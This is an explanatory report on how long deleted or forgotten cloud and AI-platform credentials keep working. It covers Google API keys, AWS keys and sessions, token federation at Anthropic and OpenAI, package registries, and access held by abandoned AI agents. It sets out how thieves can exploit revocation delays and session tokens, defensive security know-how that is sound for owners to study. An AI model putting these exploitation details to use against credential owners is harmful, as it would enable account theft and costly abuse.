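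The delay can also vary from day to day. IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2023) reproduces a December 2023 notice that AWS was investigating unusually slow propagation of new and recently changed credentials. A key deleted that day may have worked for longer than usual, although the notice doesn't mention deletions.

### Aikido's test of Google API keys

*Google API keys keep working after you delete them* describes ten trials that Leon, now at the security company Aikido, ran with colleagues over two days to measure the revocation delay. In each trial they created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. They kept sending requests because Google chooses which server handles each one, so a single refusal shows only that one server has stopped accepting the key.

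Deleted keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes. The shortest time was nearly 8 minutes and the longest nearly 23. Spot checks a few weeks later were meant to rule out a temporary network fault. Keys for Google's map and data-analysis services behaved the same way as keys for Gemini.

The share of accepted requests didn't fall steadily. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. *Threat hunters find Google API keys still usable 23 minutes after deletion* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leon as saying that more than 90% of requests worked in some minutes and fewer than 1% in others.

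A low success rate gives the owner little protection, because a thief can simply try again. If each request has a chance *p* of reaching a server that still accepts the key, the chance that at least one of *n* requests works is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At a success rate of 1%, a thief who sends four requests a second for a minute has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^240 ≈ 0.91). This assumes that Google spreads requests over its servers at random, which is only roughly true.

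The longest delay may well exceed 23 minutes. If one request in a thousand still worked, a tester sending four a second would see a success only about once every four minutes, and might stop testing while the key still worked. Leon also warns that an attacker could send requests much faster than the researchers did. There were also only ten trials, so an eleventh deletion, if it behaved like the others, would have a one-in-eleven chance of taking longer than all of them. Leon advises owners to assume that a deleted key works for 30 minutes, about seven minutes more than the longest delay observed.

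The success rate also varied by location. In five further trials, the researchers sent requests at the same time from rented machines in the eastern United States, western Europe and Southeast Asia. In the first minute of one trial, 82% of the American requests succeeded, compared with 60% of the European and 32% of the Asian. Over the whole delay, the median success rate was 22% from Asia and about 49% from the other two regions. Leon couldn't explain why the machines furthest from the United States were refused soonest, and noted that a machine in Singapore doesn't necessarily reach a server in Singapore.

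### Google's response

Google at first declined to change anything. It closed Leon's report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and described the delay as "working as intended", according to a news report on the test (Blizine, 2026).

Leon's main counterargument is that Google already revokes other credentials much faster. Deletion took effect in about five seconds for a service account key and about a minute for one of the newer Gemini keys. This shows that fast revocation is possible at Google's size, but not how much work it would take to speed up the older keys, which may depend on a different system.

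Leon's complaint about the wording of Google's deletion message is harder to answer, because the message says the key "can no longer be used to make API requests", which is false for at least the next several minutes. Owners can't speed up the deletion or ask Google whether it has finished. Leon doesn't report testing whether switching off a whole service, such as Gemini, would cut off a thief sooner than deleting the key.

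Google reopened the report on 22 May 2026, the day after Leon published the results, and gave it its most urgent priority, P0. Earlier that year, Google had similarly dismissed and later acknowledged Truffle Security's finding that ordinary keys could reach Gemini, according to PPC Land (2026). By 13 June, Google had announced no fix, according to a company blog post, *google api keys still work after deletion* (2026). Google's plan for Gemini to reject the older keys by September 2026 would protect Gemini data from a deleted key, but not the other services that accept such keys.

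An owner can also restore a deleted Google API key within 30 days, according to Google Cloud's *Manage API keys*. The restored key takes a few minutes to start working everywhere.

### Four seconds at AWS

AWS access keys stop working much sooner after deletion. Leon cites the researcher Eduard Agavriloae, who found that a deleted key kept working for about four seconds, long enough for an attacker to create new credentials.

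Four seconds is too short to copy much data, but an attacker can create a new key in that time, and it will keep working after the old one stops working. The owner sees that the leaked key is gone and may not look for another. An owner who deletes an AWS key should check afterwards for keys and users that nobody in the company created.

### Signed tokens

Some credentials outlast a deletion even without slow copying, because services accept them without asking the issuer. A self-contained token states who the holder is, what the holder may do and when the token expires, and it carries the issuer's digital signature. The service checks the signature and expiry time itself. This is fast, but the service doesn't find out when the issuer cancels a token, so it accepts the token until it expires.

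A service can also check each token against a list of cancelled ones. Every server then needs a current copy of that list, so the propagation delay returns.

AWS's temporary credentials combine the two approaches. They include a security token that indicates when they expire, and nobody can revoke them before then, according to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. But AWS looks up the permissions behind them at every request, so an owner can make them useless by removing those permissions.

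### Sessions that outlive the key

A thief with a leaked AWS key can exchange it for temporary credentials, which open a session that no longer depends on the key. Kruse warns in *What to Do If You Inadvertently Expose an AWS Access Key* that replacing the key doesn't end such sessions. They last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, and 12 hours by default, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*.

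Kruse, a security engineer at AWS, describes two ways to end these sessions early. The owner can delete the user the key belonged to, or give that user a policy that refuses every session started before a chosen time. The policy may take a few minutes to take effect. It can't stop sessions opened with the account's root login, because AWS doesn't let anyone change that login's permissions.

Google's service account keys have the same weakness. Deleting one doesn't revoke the short-lived access tokens that Google has already issued for it, according to Google Cloud's *Method*, a page in its technical reference. Those tokens last an hour by default. A thief who collected one just before the deletion could therefore have access for almost an hour, not just the five seconds that Leon measured. That is longer than with any of the ordinary API keys in Leon's test.

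In *How to expire a session using token generated in service account*, a question on Google's developer forum, GCP_USER mistakenly assumes that deleting or disabling a service account key cuts off its tokens. Disabling the entire service account can stop access immediately, but it interrupts every program using the account, according to EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* (2026). The article followed the hosting company Railway's disclosure in October 2026 of a security incident that may have exposed its customers' Google keys.

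| Deleted credential | Delay before the provider refuses it | How long access obtained earlier can last |
|---|---|---|
| Google API key, older type | 8 to 23 minutes | No separate session |
| Google API key, newer Gemini type | About 1 minute | No separate session |
| Google service account key | About 5 seconds | 1 hour by default |
| AWS access key | About 4 seconds | 15 minutes to 36 hours |

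### From discovery to the last accepted request

Suppose a company learns at 09:00 on a Monday that one of its AWS keys has leaked. Ten minutes earlier, a thief had used the key to open a session of maximum length. To avoid an outage, the company installs a new key everywhere before it deletes the old one, as Google Cloud recommends for its own credentials.

| Time | Event | Time since discovery |
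|---|---|---|
| Monday 08:50 | The thief opens a 36-hour session | 10 minutes before |
| Monday 09:00 | The company discovers the leak | 0 |
| Monday 09:05 | It creates a new key and starts installing it | 5 minutes |
| Monday 10:30 | Every program has the new key, and the company deletes the old one | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Monday 10:30, 4 seconds later | AWS accepts the last request made with the old key | 1 hour 30 minutes |
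| Tuesday 20:50 | The thief's session expires | 35 hours 50 minutes |

Of this time, propagation took four seconds, installing the new key took most of the first hour and a half, and the session kept working for the remaining 34 hours and 20 minutes. If the company had also attached Kruse's policy at 10:30, the session would have stopped working within a few minutes.

In the slowest case Leon measured, Google would accept the last request made with an older API key at about 10:53. A token obtained with a Google service account key just before the deletion would work until almost 11:30.

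The company could also have disabled the old key at 09:00 and accepted an outage. Kruse suggests basing this choice on what the key can do. If it can read or change sensitive data, the owner may want to disable it promptly. If it can only read data that was going to be public anyway, the owner can install the replacement first. Kruse also recommends disabling a key before deleting it, because the owner can switch a disabled key back on if an important program fails.

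### When minutes matter

These delays are short compared with the years that many owners leave leaked keys active. By the corrected count, half of the live keys in Truffle Security's scan of public GitHub code had been exposed for more than three years, about 70,000 times as long as Google's slowest deletion took. Nobody had deleted those keys, so it would not have helped if deletion took effect instantly.

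The delay matters most when a thief is already using the key. Developers told Johnson that their bills reached five figures within minutes of a theft, and that costs rose by thousands of dollars while they were trying to shut off access. Google can automatically raise a customer's spending cap from $250 to $100,000 if the account is more than 30 days old and has spent over $1,000. It refunded a total of $154,000 in three cases that The Register, the news site Johnson writes for, raised with the company. Johnson doesn't say how much of the spending came after the owners deleted their keys, so the bills can't be used to measure the cost of the delay itself. In Leon's test, a deleted key with access to Gemini could still reach files and stored conversations, and a refund can't undo their theft.

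A delay can also mislead investigators, who may overlook successful requests in the half hour after deletion if they assume access ended immediately. Google's traffic graph shows these successful requests under the key's name. But it groups rejected requests from all of a project's deleted keys under one "unknown" label, so investigators can't use the graph to distinguish a thief retrying a stolen key from a forgotten program using an old one.

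Slow deletion also undermines systems that create a key for a single job and delete it afterwards. If the job takes five minutes and the deleted key works for another 23, the key is live for 28 minutes, more than five times as long as its owner intended.

*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes an open standard under which every leaked credential would be "dead, or dying" within sixty seconds of its discovery. A deleted AWS key keeps working for four seconds, well within that limit. A deleted Google key keeps working for 23 minutes, which would meet the standard only if a key that is gradually ceasing to work counts as dying. But in the Monday example the company took an hour and a half to delete the key, so meeting the target would also require a person or program to revoke keys without first installing a replacement.

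## How providers shut off idle and outdated keys

Providers can also shut off keys that nobody has reported as leaked, either by disabling keys that have gone unused for some time or by retiring a whole type of key. Disabling idle keys rarely breaks anything, but it leaves forgotten keys active if a program still uses them. Retiring a key type shuts those off too, but it breaks any program whose owner hasn't replaced the key.

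### Idleness rules

GitHub revokes a personal token after a year without use. Google's refresh tokens, which keep apps connected to a person's Google account, stop working after six months without use. On 7 May 2026, Google added a rule for Gemini. According to Google's *Using Gemini API keys*, Gemini now blocks unrestricted keys that have been dormant "for an extended period". A key is unrestricted if its owner hasn't limited it to particular Google services, so it works with every service switched on in the owner's project.

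Google doesn't give the length of that period or define "dormant". The definition matters for a key that a website uses all day to display a map but has never used for Gemini. If a request to any Google service counts as use, the rule doesn't affect this key. If only requests to Gemini count, Gemini blocks the key but the map keeps working.

The only warning Google describes is a "Blocked" tag in AI Studio, the website where developers manage their Gemini keys. Someone who has forgotten a key is unlikely to look there, and AI Studio doesn't show older Google Cloud projects until the owner imports them. Missing the tag usually does little harm, because nothing depends on a dormant key.

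Suppose a provider shuts off every key that has made no request for a year:

| Key | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Left over from a finished project | None | Shut off |
| For emergencies, last used two years ago | None | Shut off, although the owner still needs it |
| In a forgotten program that downloads exchange rates every night | Daily | Keeps working |
| Leaked, and tested every month by a security scanner | Monthly | Keeps working if the provider counts tests as use |

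The third key is the hardest to identify as forgotten. The program uses it every night, which keeps it from being shut off as idle, even if nobody has read the program's results for years. The provider sees regular requests and can't tell whether anyone still wants the results.

The fourth key shows how research on leaks can delay the shutoff of leaked keys. Leon's team tested 10,000 leaked keys every day for a month. If a provider counts every accepted request as use, tests like these restart the idle period for the keys that most need to be shut off.

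A longer idle period also gives thieves more time to find a key and prevent its shutoff by using it. If there is a 5% chance each month that a thief finds an exposed idle key and starts using it, the key has a 74% chance (0.95^6) of reaching a six-month cutoff untouched and a 54% chance (0.95^12) of reaching a one-year cutoff untouched.

If AWS shut off idle keys, many old keys would probably stop working, since the typical account in Truffle Security's retest spent very little. But the bills don't show how many of the keys were idle, because a program that reads a few small files every night also costs almost nothing.

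### Map keys that gained access to Gemini

For more than a decade, Google told developers that its API keys were not secrets. A website that displayed a Google map had the key in its public code, and Google used the key mainly to decide which project to bill. This stopped being safe once Gemini accepted the same keys, as Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. An old key could gain access in three steps:

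1. A developer creates an unrestricted key and puts it in a public web page to display a map.
2. Years later, a colleague switches on Gemini in the same project to try out an idea.
3. The key in the web page now also works with Gemini, and Google doesn't notify anyone.

Anyone who copied the key from the page could then read files the company had stored through Gemini or run up charges on its account. They could also use up its quota, which would stop the company's own Gemini programs.

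A security team that judged the key harmless in 2022 would have been correct, but that judgment later became wrong even though neither the key nor the web page had changed. Keys with very broad rights at other providers can presumably gain powers in a similar way. For example, an old AWS key with full control of an account may also work with services that AWS launched after the owner created the key.

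Leon's team searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live Google keys with access to Gemini. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies and Google. One key had been on a Google product's public website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The researchers used it to retrieve a list of Gemini models.

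Mobile apps may hold many more such keys. The security company Quokka scanned 250,000 apps and found Google keys in 39.5% of them, or almost 99,000, according to PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI*. Those apps contained only a little over 35,000 different keys, so many apps must share keys. These figures don't show how many keys could use Gemini.

Leon's team reported this behaviour to Google on 21 November 2025, and four days later Google replied that it was intended. Google reclassified it as a bug on 2 December, after the team sent examples from Google's own websites. By 12 December, Google had begun blocking exposed keys from accessing Gemini.

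Victims later described large bills on internet forums and to Truffle Security. One developer reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of a theft, and the owner of a small Canadian business reported $10,000. Another developer mentioned a bill of $1 million. These are the victims' own accounts, but they show why it matters that an old map key can call an expensive AI model.

### How Google withdrew the old keys

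Google's solution was a new type of key, the auth key. Older "standard" keys identify only the project to bill, whereas an auth key acts for a particular service account, so the owner can control more precisely what the key may do. Auth keys work only with Gemini by default, and Google promises to shut off leaked ones quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May | Gemini blocks dormant unrestricted keys |
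| 28 May | AI Studio starts creating all new keys as auth keys |
| 19 June | Gemini refuses all unrestricted standard keys |
| September | Planned date for Gemini to refuse all standard keys |
| 26 September | Google removes the September deadline from its documentation |

The June change stopped unrestricted keys from calling Gemini, which was the only thing that made old map keys dangerous. It applied only to Gemini, so websites could keep displaying maps with the same keys. Owners who had forgotten their keys didn't have to do anything. The change broke only programs that called Gemini with an unrestricted key.

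In its announcement of the change, Google told those owners to restrict the existing key to Gemini or create a new one. Restricting the existing key could repair their programs, but if that key was in a public web page, it would also break the page's map and leave Gemini open to anyone who had copied the key.

AI coding tools can create the same problem, according to Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026). A tool asked to add an AI feature may reuse the project's existing public key and add Gemini to the services that key can access. Such a key counts as restricted, so the June change doesn't block it, but refusing all standard keys in September would have.

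### The September deadline

Google apparently did not keep to the September deadline. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, shows that Google kept the deadline when it edited the timeline on 16 September, but removed the deadline on 26 September. The log includes no reason for the removal and no new date up to 2 October.

Abbi Labs, which scans websites for leaked keys, updated its guide on 29 November using Google's documentation. The guide mentions only that Gemini refuses unrestricted keys, and recommends restricting an old key as one way to fix failed requests. Restricting the key wouldn't work if Gemini refused every standard key. The evidence is indirect because neither the log nor the guide includes a test of an old restricted key, but together they suggest that Google postponed or dropped the last step.

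Some tools had trouble well before September because they relied on keys starting with "AIza", as standard keys do, and the new auth keys start with "AQ". In *G-Assist Gemini plugin*, jk.markham reports that a plugin for Nvidia's G-Assist software rejected a new key for this reason. A user in the forum thread *Account restricted to AQ. prefix keys* suspected that older versions of OpenClaw and OpenCode, two AI agent tools, failed for the same reason.

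One developer complained in *Account only generating AQ. tokens, cannot create standard AIza API keys* that Google had stopped issuing the old AIza keys before the new AQ. keys worked. The developer's only workaround was to go back to an older key, which was known to be less secure. Google replied to a similar complaint, in *Account restricted to AQ. keys requesting AIza key restoration*, that it was moving away from the old keys, and asked users to report incompatible software through a form. Another user in that thread had already switched to the new keys. These few forum posts can't establish how common the failures were, but they show that replacing a key may also require updating software that the key's owner doesn't control.

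### npm and GitLab

npm and GitLab also withdrew old tokens, but each treated the existing ones differently:

| Retired credential | Treatment of existing ones | Date | What stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted Google keys | Gemini refuses them, but other Google services don't have to | 19 June 2026 | Gemini requests made with these keys |
| npm classic tokens | npm revoked them permanently | 9 December 2025 | Any program that still used one |
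| GitLab tokens without an end date | GitLab gave them an end date about a year ahead | From 14 May 2024 | Any program whose owner hadn't replaced the token |

npm's method was the most thorough. A classic token that someone had left in an old build system stopped working on the same day as one that a programmer used every morning. No owner had to find or even remember a token for npm to end it.

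GitLab gave owners about 20 months' notice, but many programs still failed on the day the first tokens expired. More notice probably wouldn't have helped much, because owners who have forgotten a token are also the least likely to read that it will expire.

Of these plans, only npm's has ended an entire type of key with no documented way to keep it, since GitLab has partly reversed its change and Google's September deadline is gone.

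### What retirement adds to an idleness rule

A provider that retires a key type can shut off every key of that type in a day, which is far faster than waiting for owners to act. The leaked keys from 2022 in GitGuardian's data were stopping working at a rate of about 8.6% a year. At that rate, it would take almost 26 years for 90% of the remaining keys to stop working (ln 0.1 / ln 0.914 ≈ 25.6).

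An idleness rule could do much of this work without breaking programs. Suppose a provider has 1,000 old keys that their owners have stopped keeping track of:

| Keys | Idleness rule | Retirement |
|---|---|---|
| 800 that nothing uses | Ends them | Ends them |
| 150 in programs that people still need | Leaves them working | Ends them and breaks the programs |
| 50 used by thieves or by programs nobody needs | Leaves them working | Ends them |

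In this example, the idleness rule shuts off 80% of the keys without breaking anything. Retirement then stops another 50 keys but breaks 150 useful programs. That probably isn't worthwhile if the 50 keys can only display maps, but it may well be if someone could use them to run up an $82,000 bill in two days.

The provider can't pick out the 50, because their requests may look much like those of the other 150. Retirement breaks all 200 programs. People notice when a program they need fails and install a new key, so only the 50 that nobody needs stay shut off. A failure can also alert owners whom emails don't reach. More than half of the warnings that Demir and colleagues sent to websites bounced.

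For the same reason, it makes sense to start with an idleness rule, as Google did with Gemini. Google began refusing all unrestricted keys in June, six weeks after it blocked the dormant ones. This order doesn't reduce the number of programs that break, but it shuts off unused keys sooner and leaves fewer keys for the more disruptive step.

Owners may also try to shut off idle keys by deleting service accounts that appear unused, but usage records can be incomplete. Google warns that requests made with an auth key don't appear in the usage figures for the service account behind it. An owner who deleted every service account with no recorded use could therefore break a program that calls Gemini every day.

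How long it helps to retire an old type of key depends on whether the replacement keys expire. New npm tokens that can publish packages last at most 90 days, so they can't build up over the years as classic tokens did. Google's instructions for auth keys give no expiry date. An auth key that its owner forgets in 2026 may still work in 2036 unless Google notices that it has leaked or retires that type of key too.

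## Replacing lasting keys with short-lived tokens

Workload identity federation avoids forgotten keys by giving a program short-lived tokens instead of a lasting key. The program gets these tokens after the platform it runs on confirms its identity. Google Cloud introduced the term and the practice in 2021, according to *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026). Federation became generally available for Claude on 17 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). OpenAI also offers it.

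### One program, step by step

Suppose a company has a program that asks Claude to summarise new bug reports every night. It runs on GitHub Actions, a GitHub service that runs programs automatically. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes three entries that an administrator first has to create in the company's account:

- an issuer, which registers GitHub Actions as a platform whose statements the company trusts;
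- a service account, which the program will act as;
- a rule, which sets out which program may use the service account and how long its tokens last.

The rule has to be specific because GitHub Actions signs statements for all its customers. A rule that accepted any statement from GitHub would let strangers use the company's account. Anthropic rejects rules that check neither the program's identity nor any other detail about it.

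Each night, the exchange works like this:

1. GitHub Actions gives the program an identity token. This is a short statement with GitHub's digital signature. It names the issuer and the program's repository, and includes an expiry time.
2. The software library that the program uses to call Claude sends the identity token to Anthropic, along with the ID of the rule.
3. Anthropic checks the signature against GitHub's public keys. It also checks that the issuer is the registered one, that the identity token hasn't expired and that its details satisfy the rule.
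4. Anthropic returns an access token with an expiry time.
5. The library sends the access token with every request. Two minutes before it expires, the library repeats the exchange to get a new one.

By default, the program can exchange an identity token only once if the token carries a serial number, so a thief who finds a used one in a log file can't exchange it again. According to Anthropic's *WIF reference*, every rejected identity token gets the same error message, so an attacker can't work out by trial and error what the rule requires. The administrator can look up the reason for a rejection in the account's authentication history.

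### How long the tokens last

Anthropic lets the administrator choose a token lifetime between one minute and 24 hours. The default is one hour, although the setup wizard fills in ten minutes. An access token can't last more than twice the time left on the identity token. By default, Anthropic refuses identity tokens that last more than an hour, so an access token lasts about two hours at most. To get the full 24 hours, a company would have to raise that limit and use identity tokens that last at least 12 hours.

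OpenAI is stricter. According to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, its access tokens last at most an hour and never outlive the identity token.

| Time left on the identity token | Anthropic access token, default rule | OpenAI access token, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |

OpenAI's exchange doesn't return a refresh token, and Anthropic's reference doesn't list one in the response. To renew its access, the program has to get a new identity token from its platform. A thief who copies both tokens to another computer can't do that, so the thief has access only until the tokens expire.

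### Cloud servers and software packages

AWS uses a similar method for programs on its own servers. A rented server can have a role, which is a set of permissions, and programs there fetch temporary credentials from AWS. These can last from a few minutes to several hours, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*. AWS automatically makes new ones available at least five minutes before the old ones expire.

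Software registries use federation for the build systems that test and publish new package versions. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, introduced "trusted publishing" in April 2023. RubyGems followed in December 2023, and npm and the Rust registry crates.io followed in 2025, according to *two factor authentication across package registries* (2026).

With trusted publishing, a package's maintainers register the workflow (the automated script) that may publish it. When that workflow runs, the build system gives it an identity token, which PyPI exchanges for an upload token that lasts 15 minutes. One upload token can cover several packages if they all trust the same workflow, according to PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details*.

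npm also puts a time limit on unused registrations. A new registration expires unless the workflow publishes successfully within two days. After that first success, npm ties the registration to the repository's permanent identity. This presumably stops someone who later takes over an abandoned repository name from inheriting the right to publish.

### What changes when a token leaks

As with a key that expires, a token that a thief copies at a random moment has half its lifetime left on average:

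| Token | Lifetime | Average time left for the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, setup wizard | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| PyPI upload token | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Anthropic default, OpenAI maximum | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Anthropic maximum | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| API key without an end date | Unlimited | Until someone or something ends it |

Anthropic's token lasts one hour, and the library replaces it after 58 minutes. A token in use therefore has between 2 and 60 minutes left, with an average of 31.

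The leaked keys from 2022 that still worked in January 2025 had a half-life of about 7.7 years. Half of all stolen one-hour tokens stop working within about 30 minutes, so the old keys' half-life is roughly 135,000 times as long.

Short-lived tokens help most when nobody notices a leak, because a token that expires after an hour is useless to anyone who finds it in a public repository the next day.

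Half an hour is still long enough for some attacks. Some developers reported five-figure bills within minutes, though the developer who reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours would have lost about $850 in half an hour if the thief spent at a steady rate.

Publishing a malicious package takes only one upload. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, in which the malicious versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A thief with a 15-minute token could have uploaded any of these versions, and they would have stayed online after the token expired.

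An attacker who gets malicious code into a trusted publishing workflow can publish from there without taking the token elsewhere. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) therefore goes too far in claiming that nobody can steal or reuse these tokens. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers. PyPI advises maintainers to protect a trusted publisher as carefully as an API token.

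### Lasting secrets earlier in the chain

Anthropic warns that using a long-lived secret to get identity tokens can undermine federation. Suppose the company moves its bug-report program to an office computer. No platform can confirm the identity of that computer, so a developer stores an AWS access key on it, and the program uses the key to get identity tokens from AWS.

The program still exchanges each identity token for a Claude token that lasts an hour. But a thief who copies the AWS key can get a new identity token, and then a new Claude token, as often as necessary. The thief's access to Claude lasts as long as the AWS key, which has no expiry date.

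Certificates can cause a similar problem at OpenAI, which also accepts them as proof of a program's identity but doesn't check whether they have been revoked. If a certificate's private key leaks, the company using it has to change its OpenAI settings as well as revoke the certificate. Otherwise, the thief can keep getting tokens until the certificate expires.

Refresh tokens are another lasting secret. A developer who logs in to Claude interactively doesn't need an API key, but Anthropic's login tool saves a refresh token in a file on the developer's computer. Anthropic's reference doesn't give the token's lifetime. Salesforce's refresh tokens last indefinitely by default. A thief who copies such a file may keep access for as long as one who steals an API key.

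The old API key can also remain in use after the company sets up federation. If Anthropic's library finds an API key in the program's settings, it uses the key and ignores the federation settings. The company may think it has switched while the program still sends the old key every night. Anthropic therefore tells customers to remove the key from every place that supplies it, confirm that the program now uses federation, and then delete the key. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, by contrast, uses federation even if it also finds an API key.

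A 2024 attack on the Python package ultralytics shows why revoking old tokens matters. According to Santos-Grueiro, attackers published two malicious versions through the project's own workflow and two later ones with an API token that nobody had revoked. Securing the workflow would not have stopped the later two.

### Access that renews itself

A program that runs all day with one-hour tokens gets a new one every 58 minutes, or about 9,000 a year. Nobody has to approve any of them or confirm that the program still needs access.

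The program keeps its access as long as its platform issues identity tokens, the rule and the service account exist, and the account can pay. Anthropic's sample record of a rule includes a creation date but no end date. OpenAI advises customers to review their rules and remove unused ones, which works only if somebody remembers to do it.

In effect, federation works like an idleness rule with a limit of one hour. A program that stops asking for tokens soon has none, while a program that keeps asking keeps its access:

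| What happens | API key without an end date | Federation with one-hour tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The company deletes the program and its repository but forgets about its access | Any copy of the key keeps working | The last token expires within an hour |
| The program keeps running, but nobody reads its results | Keeps working | Keeps working |
| A thief copies the credential | The thief has access until the key ends | The thief has access for half an hour on average |
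| A thief takes over the repository | The thief has access if the key is there | The thief can get new tokens until someone intervenes |

The first row shows a real improvement, since many leaked keys seem to belong to abandoned experiments. The second row, which covers an AI agent left running without supervision, shows no improvement.

An administrator can end the program's access by archiving the rule. Anthropic then immediately stops issuing tokens under it, but tokens already issued stay valid until they expire, according to Anthropic's *Archive Federation Rule*. With the default lifetime, the program can therefore keep working for up to an hour, longer than the 23 minutes that the slowest Google API key took to stop working. With the wizard's setting, it can keep working for at most ten minutes.

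An auditor can also tell little from a token's age about how long a program has had access. A token issued ten minutes ago may belong to a program that someone set up five years ago and nobody has reviewed since. The auditor would need to know when someone created the rule that lets the program get tokens, and when anyone last confirmed that the program still needs access. Secret scanning can't find a forgotten rule, because the rule contains no secret.

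npm offers a way to bring a person back into the process. Under staged publishing, generally available since May 2026, a build system uploads a new version to a holding area, and a maintainer has to approve it with a second factor. A forgotten build system could go on uploading versions, but nobody could install them without that approval.

### How many organisations have switched

The best recent figures on cloud accounts come from Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), which covers thousands of the company's customers. Datadog looked at how those that use GitHub Actions connect it to their cloud accounts:

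| Cloud provider | Only short-lived tokens | Both | Only lasting keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Google Cloud | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Azure, Microsoft's cloud | 5% | 52% | 43% |

Among Datadog's customers on AWS, the share using only short-lived tokens was 37% in 2024 and 45% in 2025. These customers pay for software that monitors their systems, so they may be more careful than the average company.

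Yet old keys have become more common. Among AWS users with an access key, the share whose oldest key is more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. For Google Cloud service accounts, it rose from about 17% to 29%. Only Microsoft's figure has fallen recently, from about 17% in 2024 to 13%.

Companies evidently still create new keys while leaving many old ones in place. Of the AWS users with keys, 43% had created theirs within the past year. The other 57% had a key more than a year old, close to the 59% that Datadog (2025) reported the year before. If companies had switched to tokens and stopped creating keys, the remaining keys would be older on average.

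Estimates for software packages vary even more, because each source counts something different. PyPI (2025) reports that more than 50,000 projects use trusted publishing, or roughly one in twenty of the approximately 929,000 packages it held in August 2026. But many packages on the registry rarely or never publish a new version. Santos-Grueiro sampled only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, and found that 40% of those on PyPI and 13% of those on crates.io had used a trusted publisher at least once.

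Santos-Grueiro reports that 43% of the sampled npm packages had provenance, a signed record of the workflow that built a release. This figure doesn't measure how many use trusted publishing, because a workflow can add such a record while publishing with an ordinary token.

Trusted publishing's share of files uploaded to PyPI rose from about 10% in February 2024 to over 25% in October 2025, according to PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025). Total uploads grew from 241,000 to 377,000 files a month over the same period. Uploads by other methods therefore also rose, from about 217,000 to about 280,000 a month, though more slowly than those by trusted publishing.

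### Why lasting keys persist

Organisations still use lasting keys partly because they are convenient. Microsoft creates them by default when a customer sets up an AI service in Azure, and 97% of the organisations in Datadog's data leave this setting unchanged. In the same data, only 17% of Amazon Bedrock users have lasting Bedrock keys, while nearly half of Gemini users have lasting Gemini keys.

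Federation also doesn't cover every task. OpenAI's federated tokens can't manage an organisation's settings, so a program that does this still needs an Admin key. npm's trusted publishing doesn't work on build machines that a company runs itself, and a build system that downloads private packages still needs an ordinary token. npm now allows up to ten trusted workflows per package, but until September 2026 it allowed only one. Under that limit, some maintainers kept a long-lived token for versions they published another way, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

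A program on a developer's own computer often has no platform to verify its identity. Anthropic recommends API keys for local development, prototypes and scripts, which are also the kinds of project people easily forget.

Federation also takes work to set up. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, says many maintainers look after hundreds of packages and have to configure each one by hand. It considered trusted publishing not ready for critical projects and said it would not have prevented attacks such as Shai-Hulud. For small or critical projects, it recommends that maintainers publish from their own computers with a second factor and cancel the login token afterwards. npm's staged publishing partly addresses the foundation's objection, since malicious code in a workflow can't complete the maintainer's second-factor check.

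In *Anthropic Workload Identity Federation*, Davé similarly complains that each program needs three entries in Anthropic's settings, and that a company has to repeat the work for every provider. Davé's employer, Aembit, sells software that manages such access centrally. The first complaint is overstated, because one issuer can serve many rules, so a second program on GitHub Actions needs at most a new rule and a new service account. The second is fair, although Davé's claim that OpenAI uses only API keys is out of date.

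npm plans to remove some of the choice. From January 2027, GitHub intends to stop npm tokens that skip the second factor from publishing packages directly. They will still be able to download private packages and upload new versions for a maintainer to approve. Build systems that publish without human approval will then have to use trusted publishing.

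## Whether an abandoned AI agent's credentials outlast its operator's attention

An abandoned agent is an AI agent that keeps running after its operator has stopped watching or directing it. It needs several services, and it stops doing its job as soon as one essential service refuses its requests. Its other credentials stay valid until each one expires or is revoked, so an agent can fail in its first month and leave behind keys that work for years.

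### What a simple agent needs

Suppose a small software company has an agent that reads customers' emails every night, looks for matching bug reports in the company's code repository, and posts a summary in the staff chat. It needs a host (the computer it runs on), a language model, a mailbox, a repository and a messaging account. The operator could cut off any of these, but some events end access even if the operator does nothing:

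| What the agent needs | What can end it without any act by the operator |
|---|---|
| Host, here a rented server | Missed payments |
| Language model | Expiry of the key, no credit left, a failed card, retirement of the model |
| Mailbox, through a Google refresh token | Six months without use, closure of the mailbox |
| Repository, through a GitHub token | An end date if the token has one, a year without use, removal of the token's user |
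| Messaging account, through a Slack app token | Closure of the company's Slack account |

A provider may also revoke a leaked credential or retire a whole type of key. The idleness rules in the table affect the agent only after it has failed, because until then it uses the mailbox and the repository every night.

An agent can also lose access to one service and keep using the others. If its Slack token stopped working, the agent would still read the mail and run up charges for the model. The only sign would be that its summaries stopped appearing in Slack, and people who had already stopped reading them wouldn't notice.

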